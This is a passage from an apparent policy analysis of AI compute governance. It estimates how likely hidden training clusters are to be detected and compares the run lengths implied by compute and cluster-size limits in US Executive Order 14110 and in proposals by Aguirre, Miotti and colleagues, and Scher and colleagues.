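The most important assumption is that every inspected chip that took part in the run holds a snapshot. In Shavit's example, each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, so 95 per cent of the chips have at least one after 30 days. Less frequent snapshots would mainly make short runs harder to detect. If each chip saved one only every 100 days on average, 26 per cent would have at least one after 30 days, and inspecting 22 chips after a 30-day run would detect it only 44 per cent of the time. A run ten times as long on a tenth of the chips would still have an 80 per cent chance of being detected, because each chip would collect more snapshots.

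The verifier must also have a complete list of the owner's chips, keep inspecting at the same rate for years, and be able to tell if someone has tampered with a chip. AI chips also do other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, and Shavit sees no straightforward way to distinguish it from training. Some chips would therefore have to be exempt from saving snapshots, and the guarantee would cover only the rest.

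None of this applies to unregistered chips. The verifier has no list of them to sample from, and they may not save snapshots. Inspecting registered chips has zero chance of finding a run on unregistered ones, even if the inspections continue for k times as long.

### Finding chips on no register

The verifier instead has to find the site, or someone who knows about it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes three methods that rely mainly on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Besides AI engineers, an undeclared cluster involves officials who approve it, builders and technicians who work on it, suppliers who deliver chips and power equipment, and administrators who handle the contracts. Meta's paper on Llama 3 lists 529 contributors, and OpenAI's on GPT-4 lists 287, not counting Microsoft's staff.

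Supplier records, financial audits, satellite images and inspections of suspect sites can add to this evidence. In nuclear verification, the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence services. According to the same analysis, it is unclear how well methods that rely on people would work for AI, because that depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. That number could fall as AI systems take over engineering work.

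That analysis covers "large-scale" activity, and a long run on a small cluster can meet one of its definitions but not the other. It defines a large-scale cluster as one with the power of thousands of high-end chips, and large-scale compute use as the amount of work that thousands of chips can do in several months. A three-year run on 1,000 H100-equivalents does as much work as 12,000 would in three months, so it counts as large-scale use even though the cluster is too small to count as large-scale. A search for undeclared large-scale clusters would not target that cluster.

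In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) expect satellites to find most sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents (about 10 megawatts) if nobody deliberately hides them. An image classifier they cite found every data centre above that size in its test and missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents draws about 1 megawatt and looks much like other commercial buildings from outside. The world has between 1,300 and 30,000 data centres of at least that size, so power use alone is weak evidence of what a building is for. If the owner does hide the site, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that even a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents would go undetected.

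Sales data narrow the search only for much larger clusters. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the others but would still leave about a million unaccounted for. The example cluster would hold a thousandth of that number.

### How exposure accumulates

Suppose that the verifier has the same chance of discovering a site in every month that the site exists. If h is the yearly rate of discovery, the chance of finding it within t years is

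P(t) = 1 − exp(−ht)

| Rate of discovery h | 3 months | 1 year | 3 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 a year | 2% | 10% | 26% | 63% |
| 0.3 a year | 7% | 26% | 59% | 95% |
| 1 a year | 22% | 63% | 95% | nearly 100% |

These rates are only illustrations, but they show that most ten-year runs can be detected even when the detection rate is so low that a three-month run would almost never be caught.

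Evidence from people and records can expose a cluster as soon as its owner fails to declare the chips, which may be long before training begins. If the actor with 1,000 chips waits 13 months and then trains for 11, former employees or sales records could expose the cluster at any time in those 24 months, while signs that the chips are running would appear only in the last 11. At a constant detection rate of 0.3 a year over the 24 months, the chance of discovery is 45 per cent, compared with 59 per cent for the three-year run.

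Assuming a constant discovery rate probably overstates how much a longer run raises the chance of detection. If a satellite image can't distinguish a site from a warehouse, taking more images may not help. Suppose half of all hidden sites have a discovery rate of 1 a year and the other half can't be found at all. The verifier would then find 32 per cent of the sites in one year and 48 per cent in three, but never more than half. With a constant rate of 0.5 for every site, the average of the two, it would find 78 per cent in three years. A site that has gone unnoticed for two years is therefore more likely than a new one to be hard to find.

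### More time or a smaller target

Long runs may be easier to detect because they give the verifier more time to find them. A three-month run can start and finish between two visits to a region, whereas a three-year run has to stay hidden through every visit, staff departure and new intelligence source in that period. If an agreement slowed progress enough for Rahman's 740-day optimum to apply, inspectors would have more than five times as long to find a run as they would with the 4.5-month optimum at present rates of progress. But long runs could also be harder to detect, because they need fewer chips for the same compute, and a smaller site uses less power and probably employs fewer people.

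Both effects fit into the formula if the rate of discovery is proportional to n^β, where n is the number of chips and β describes how strongly detection depends on size. For a fixed amount of training compute, a run k times as long uses 1/k of the chips. Its total exposure, h × t, therefore changes by a factor of

k × (1/k)^β = k^(1 − β)

The longer run is easier to catch if β is less than 1 and harder to catch if β is more than 1. The next table compares a three-month run on 12,000 chips with slower runs that do the same work, assuming a 50 per cent chance of finding the 12,000-chip cluster during the three-month run.

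| β | 12,000 chips for 3 months | 3,000 chips for 1 year | 1,000 chips for 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (size makes no difference) | 50% | 94% | nearly 100% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 75% | 91% |
| 1 (proportional to size) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 50% | 29% | 18% |
| 2 | 50% | 16% | 6% |

Sampling registered chips corresponds to β = 1, which is why run length made so little difference there. β is probably different for other methods. For evidence from people, it may well be below 1, because a smaller cluster needs fewer technicians but someone still has to order the project, pay for it and design the run. For satellite images, β is probably well above 1 between 10,000 and 1,000 H100-equivalents, where Koopmanschap and Barten expect the distinguishing features to fade.

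This formula doesn't fit procurement records, because most purchases happen once, before the run. The chance of detection through these records depends on the number of chips and hardly at all on the length of the run, apart from later purchases of replacements. For the same compute, a slower run on fewer chips therefore leaves less evidence in procurement records.

The argument that a longer run lets a developer use a smaller site, which is harder to detect, is strongest for a state that is still deciding how large a cluster to build. An actor that already has a fixed stock of 1,000 chips doesn't make its site any smaller by training for three years instead of one, so the longer run only gives others more time to detect it.

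A longer run also gives the verifier more time to respond. Suppose that investigating a report and stopping the run takes two months. If β is 1, the verifier has a 50 per cent chance of finding the three-month run before it ends, and the same chance of finding the three-year run. But its chance of finding the run early enough to stop it is only 21 per cent for the three-month run, compared with 48 per cent for the three-year run. Stopping a run before it ends matters because, as Shavit points out, the owner of a finished model can copy it without anyone noticing.

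The risk of discovery can also shorten the run an actor would choose. If discovery is possible only during training and ends the project, the run with the highest expected effective compute by a deadline lasts 1/(g + h) years instead of 1/g. At a discovery rate, h, of 0.3 a year, the optimum falls from 10.9 months to 8.6 if methods improve threefold a year, and from about 30 months to 17 if they improve 1.5-fold. Good intelligence would therefore matter most under an agreement that slows research, because actors would otherwise choose longer runs.

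### How long detection takes

For declared chips, a verifier can largely choose how fast it detects violations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* estimates that most of its methods can work X times faster at about X times the cost, for example by checking declarations every few days instead of every few months. Past some point, more speed adds little, because requests for clarification and political decisions also take days. The estimate is less useful for undeclared sites, since paying for twice as many satellite images doesn't halve the search time if the site can't be recognised in any of them.

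Koopmanschap and Barten estimate what sizes of site the verifier can find, but not how long finding them would take. They stress that the figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on a single open study, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. In their framework, the search for existing chips would end once the verifier had found them all, provided no new chips escaped control. A long search could therefore shrink the stock of ungoverned chips, but they don't estimate how quickly.

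Neither a smallest detectable size nor a rating of "unclear" can be converted into a yearly rate of discovery. Estimating that rate would require records of how long undeclared sites of different sizes stayed hidden, including those found only after a run had ended. The estimate would also have to allow for sites that were never found, because the known cases alone would make detection look faster than it is. Without such data, a rule that relies on inspectors finding a hidden cluster within, say, two years rests on an assumption about h and β that neither analysis tests.

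## Run lengths implied by limits on cluster size

Many rules for AI training pair a cap on a run's total compute, in FLOP, with a limit on the speed of a cluster, in FLOP/s. Owners of clusters below the speed limit need no licence or inspection. That is safe only if such a cluster would take impractically long to reach the cap. At 40 per cent utilisation, the time it would take is

implied run length = compute cap ÷ (0.4 × speed limit)

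### Four pairs of limits

US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, set reporting thresholds of 10²⁶ FLOP for training a model and 10²⁰ FLOP/s for a cluster. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), an essay against building AI that surpasses people, proposes reporting from 10²⁵ FLOP and 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti et al., 2025) would require licences from 10²⁵ FLOP and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and require monitoring of every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents.

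| Rule or proposal | Compute cap | Speed limit | H100s at that speed | Implied run length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 101,000 | 29 days |
| Aguirre | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | 1,010 | 9.5 months |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s | 16 | 5.0 years |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 101 | 7.9 years |

The longest of these run lengths is a hundred times the shortest. The executive order implies a run of one month, shorter than the three months that the largest documented language-model runs have taken. A cluster of 34,000 H100s, running at a third of the order's speed limit, could therefore have reached 10²⁶ FLOP in about three months. In *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, the law firm Fenwick reads one section of the order as applying the 10²⁶ threshold only to models trained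 in a single data centre above the speed limit. On that reading, the section would not have required anyone to report the run on 34,000 chips. Fenwick adds that methods for training across several sites could also put a run outside the section's scope.

The 9.5 months implied by Aguirre's limits fit the essay's description of the speed limit as about 1,000 H100s and the cap as several months of their work. This run length is also close to the optimum at current rates of progress. The essay's higher pair of limits, 10²⁷ FLOP and 10²⁰ FLOP/s, doesn't imply a run length, although the same calculation would again give 9.5 months. The 10²⁰ FLOP/s limit restricts how fast a finished model may run, so that it can't operate too quickly for people to control.

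Scher and colleagues calculate that reaching the cap under their own limits would take two years, not five. They assume that the chips use the faster 8-bit format, which doubles the peak speed, and reach 50 per cent utilisation. Their agreement counts an 8-bit operation as a full operation, so a violator could reach the cap that quickly. They call a two-year run "somewhat impractical". MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, a companion piece, adds that a 730-day run would be unprecedented and might be detected, but that clusters as small as 16 H100s probably cannot be monitored reliably.

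The run's unusual length offers less protection than it seems to, because Rahman's optimal run length is 740 days under an agreement that slows research. A violator with 16 H100s would therefore have little reason to prefer a shorter run.

Scher and colleagues' other reasons for choosing 16 are practical. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hobbyists rarely own that many. A lower limit would also be even harder to enforce. They expect data centres with 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find, are unsure about those with 1,000, and think those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

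Miotti and colleagues' limits leave the widest margin. Their proposal, published by the campaign group ControlAI, would require developers to submit detailed plans for reducing risks before they could get a licence to train above 10²⁵ FLOP. A single cluster just under 10¹⁷ FLOP/s would take 7.9 years to reach that threshold, and ten would take 9.5 months if they worked together with no loss of efficiency. The proposal's outright bans, at 10²⁷ FLOP and 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, also imply a run of 7.9 years.

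Limits on cluster size and training compute can be poorly matched if they come from different rules. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) mentions 10²⁰ FLOP/s and 10²⁵ FLOP as typical figures in regulatory proposals. A rule that combined them would exempt clusters that could reach the 10²⁵ FLOP cap in three days.

### How many ungoverned chips a cap can tolerate

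The same calculation in reverse gives the largest stock of ungoverned hardware that can't reach a cap within a given time. One H100-equivalent does about 1.25 × 10²² FLOP of useful training a year, so

tolerable stock = compute cap ÷ (1.25 × 10²² × run length in years)

| Compute cap | 3-month run | 1-year run | 2-year run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 320 | 80 | 40 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,200 | 800 | 400 |
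| 10²⁶ FLOP | 32,000 | 8,000 | 4,000 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 320,000 | 80,000 | 40,000 |

These numbers are totals for all the chips that one actor could use together. Two hidden sites with 400 chips each are as dangerous as one with 800 if the actor can link them without losing much efficiency.

A regulator who assumes three-month runs will allow eight times too many chips if a developer trains for two years. That is a serious error, but choosing the wrong cap on training compute could easily be worse, since the proposals above for an outright ban range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a factor of 1,000.

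The cap also determines whether satellites are useful. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit for satellite detection at roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. A site just below that size would need eight years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP and almost ten months to reach 10²⁶, but only a month to reach 10²⁵.

Better methods can soon matter as much as run length. If the compute needed for a capability falls threefold a year, it falls eightfold in 23 months. The same eightfold fall takes 11 months if the rate is tenfold a year, and a little over five years if it is 1.5-fold a year.

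An actor can also combine the two by waiting for better methods and then training. Suppose a rule has to keep a capability out of reach for H years, and the capability takes C FLOP with today's methods. If H is longer than 1/g, the actor's best plan is to train for the last 1/g years. Measured in today's compute, that run is worth exp(gH − 1)/g years of training, so

tolerable stock = C × g ÷ (1.25 × 10²² × exp(gH − 1))

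If H is shorter than 1/g, the actor does best by starting immediately, and the simpler formula applies. The next table gives the tolerable number of H100-equivalents for a capability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today.

| Years the rule has to hold | No progress in methods | 1.5 times a year | 3 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| 2 | 400 | 400 | 270 |
| 3 | 270 | 260 | 89 |
| 5 | 160 | 120 | 10 |
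| 10 | 80 | 15 | less than 1 |

The number depends mostly on how long the actor can train if the rule has to hold for a year or two, and mostly on whether methods keep improving if it has to hold for five years or more. The lowest numbers are extrapolations rather than forecasts. They assume that new methods keep reaching the actor and work as well in small runs as in large ones, which Gundlach and colleagues' experiments give reason to doubt. Chip failures would raise the numbers slightly.

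### Lowering the limits over time

When a FLOP cap falls to keep pace with better methods, the limit on cluster size has to fall too. If Scher and colleagues' agreement lowered its cap to 10²³ FLOP but still left clusters of 16 H100s unmonitored, the time such a cluster would need to reach the cap would drop from five years to six months.

Lowering both limits at the same rate keeps the run length constant, but the limits would soon cover ordinary computers. At threefold progress a year, the limit of 16 H100-equivalents would have to fall to one within two and a half years. Scher and colleagues use this argument to justify the most controversial part of their agreement, a ban on research into better training methods. Without the ban, they expect consumer computers to become dangerous eventually, and they think monitoring those computers would be wrong even if it were possible. Aguirre proposes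 no such ban, but concedes that a compute limit wouldn't be useful for very long if the most capable systems improved as fast as image recognition has, by a factor of 2.5 a year.

Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel regularly test new models and lower the limits when one reaches a given level of performance with less compute than earlier models needed. They would add a substantial safety margin because such tests are imprecise. The limits also need a margin for progress between reviews. If the panel meets once a year and methods improve threefold in that time, the limits have to start at a third of the level based on the tests. The panel would also miss methods developers keep secret.

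European Union law lets the Commission change its threshold without a full vote in Parliament. In Scher and colleagues' agreement, the head of the technical body could change the limits at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. Either country could therefore keep an outdated limit in force.

MIRI tries to allow for some of this. It expects an agreement to take effect one or two years after its proposal, so it set the cap below the compute used for models such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, it would fall ninefold in two years. MIRI acknowledges that its choice of cap is still a gamble, because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system needs.

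### Adding a memory limit

Scher and colleagues limit the memory of an unmonitored cluster as well as its speed. Its AI chips can have at most 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, the amount on 16 H100s. Most other AI chips have more memory relative to their speed than the H100, so a cluster of them reaches the memory limit before the speed limit.

| Chip | Number allowed by the speed limit | Number allowed by the memory limit | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP within both limits |
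|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 80 GB | 16 | 16 | 5.0 years |
| H200, 141 GB | 16 | 9 | 8.9 years |
| A100, 80 GB | 50 | 16 | 15.9 years |
| V100, 32 GB | 126 | 40 | 15.8 years |

For the A100 and V100, the memory limit triples the implied run length. Older chips like these are the most likely to lack on-chip controls, so the memory limit helps where it is most needed, provided the verifier can find the chips.

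The stated purpose of the memory limit is to prevent illicit training spread over several small clusters. When sites with slow links between them train one model, each site often holds a complete copy of it. At the usual 16 bytes per parameter, the limit of 1,280 gigabytes allows a copy with 80 billion parameters. By the 20-token rule, the best size for an ordinary model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP is about 91 billion parameters, which is slightly too large to fit.

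Software has already made it possible to train larger models within the memory limit. At the 7 bytes per parameter that Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues achieved, the same memory holds about 180 billion parameters. Yuan and colleagues keep the whole model in the server's ordinary memory, which the limit doesn't count. The memory limit therefore caps the number of older chips more reliably than it caps the size of the model.

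Al Ramiah and colleagues also consider the speed of a chip's memory and of the links between chips. They would use these for secondary checks or investigations, because the measures are too complex and variable to trigger a rule by themselves.

### Counting resumed and staged training as one run

If each continuation from a checkpoint counted as a new run, the actor with 1,000 H100-equivalents could match the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B in four stages without exceeding 10²⁵ FLOP in any of them. Each stage would last less than ten months.

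Aguirre closes this gap by counting all the computing that could have affected a model. A fine-tuned model's total includes the training of the original model, and a distilled model's total includes the training of the larger model it learned from. Discarded trials don't count if people chose which ones to discard.

The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models take a similar approach for a single developer. They treat everything the developer does to a model after its large pre-training run starts as development of the same model, and the cumulative compute total includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. If another company modifies the model using more than a third of the original's training compute, that company counts as the provider of a new model.

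The US AI Diffusion rule, which the government dropped in May 2025, had a comparable test for closed models built on open ones. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, it covered such a model if the additional training used more than 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, or more than a quarter of the total.

Tests based on a share of the original compute work only if regulators add up successive changes. Otherwise, a developer could increase the total almost tenfold through eight modifications, each adding just under a third to the compute of the latest version.

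By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and had published the weights of many of them. A purely cumulative cap would make any further training of these models illegal, however small. Scher and colleagues' agreement therefore sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for post-training, and counts any further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training. *Article IV*, a closely related treaty draft from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, has the same limits. In both texts, a country that discovers a run above a limit has to halt it, and the run can resume only with approval.

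The limit on cluster size enforces the post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP much less well than the main cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. Sixteen H100s would take five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP but only six months to reach 10²³, or 73 days under Scher and colleagues' own assumptions. An actor who can start from a capable open model therefore has less need for a long run. Keeping a hidden cluster from reaching 10²³ FLOP within a year would mean limiting it to eight H100-equivalents. Scher and colleagues mention eight as a possible future limit, though they don't derive it this way.

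### Cost and intrusiveness

Low thresholds affect many more developers. Clark (2024), in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, estimated that a run of 10²⁵ FLOP cost about $10 million, including an allowance for bugs and failures, and one of 10²⁶ FLOP about $104 million. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, worried that the lower threshold would bring too many companies under intensive testing. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. A run at MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP costs about $1 million.

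MIRI accepts that setting a cap too low would sacrifice a great deal of value, but considers setting it too high much more dangerous. The agreement limits the loss by letting people keep using existing models and allowing exceptions for work such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. Developers could also train new models with up to 10²² FLOP without asking permission.

Another objection is that enforcing such limits would require intrusive surveillance. Aguirre replies that only a few large companies make AI chips, so a government could enforce limits through those companies. Inspectors would receive usage data from large clusters but wouldn't see the models or their training data. Software updates could add some of the controls to existing chips.

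That answer works least well for the chips that are most likely to go ungoverned. Scher and colleagues point out that owners could refuse to update their chips, and they consider remote checks too easy to circumvent if nobody knows where a chip is. Their agreement would use sales records, interviews, police investigations and physical inspections to locate every cluster above the limit. Some owners of small clusters would have to move their chips to a monitored data centre and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

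Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could misuse such powers. They propose narrow authority, transparency and multilateral control as safeguards, and argue that a company or government with its own superintelligence would be a greater threat to freedom. This comparison will persuade only people who think that superintelligence is a realistic prospect. For anyone else, searching for clusters of 17 chips is a serious intrusion, and a limit nearer 1,000 would be easier to defend.

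### Old chips as a share of a growing stock

Critics of searching for existing chips argue that new production will soon dwarf them. The share of old chips does fall quickly if the computing power of AI chips sold keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, as in Epoch AI's figures, but it falls more slowly if an agreement holds sales at today's level. The shares in the table are based on the assumption that the world's stock has grown as fast as sales until now, and they exclude chip failures. The last two columns are based on the assumptions that 9 per cent of chips fail each year and that methods improve threefold.

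| Years from now | Today's chips as a share of the stock, sales growing | The same share, sales constant | Today's chips still working | What they can do towards a fixed capability, compared with now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 52% | 91% | 2.7 times |
| 3 | 6% | 27% | 76% | 21 times |
| 5 | 1% | 18% | 64% | 155 times |

The falling share is reassuring only if the rule is meant to stop an actor from catching up with leading developers. Scher and colleagues want to keep everyone from reaching a particular capability, and they reply to critics that the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips. If the average AI chip is about as fast as an H100, the 800 H100-equivalents that could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in a year are about 0.004 per cent of the 20.2 million AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten count worldwide.

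Chips that data centres retire could add to the ungoverned stock. Scher and colleagues' agreement therefore treats broken and surplus chips as working ones until inspectors certify their destruction, and bans selling salvaged parts without permission.
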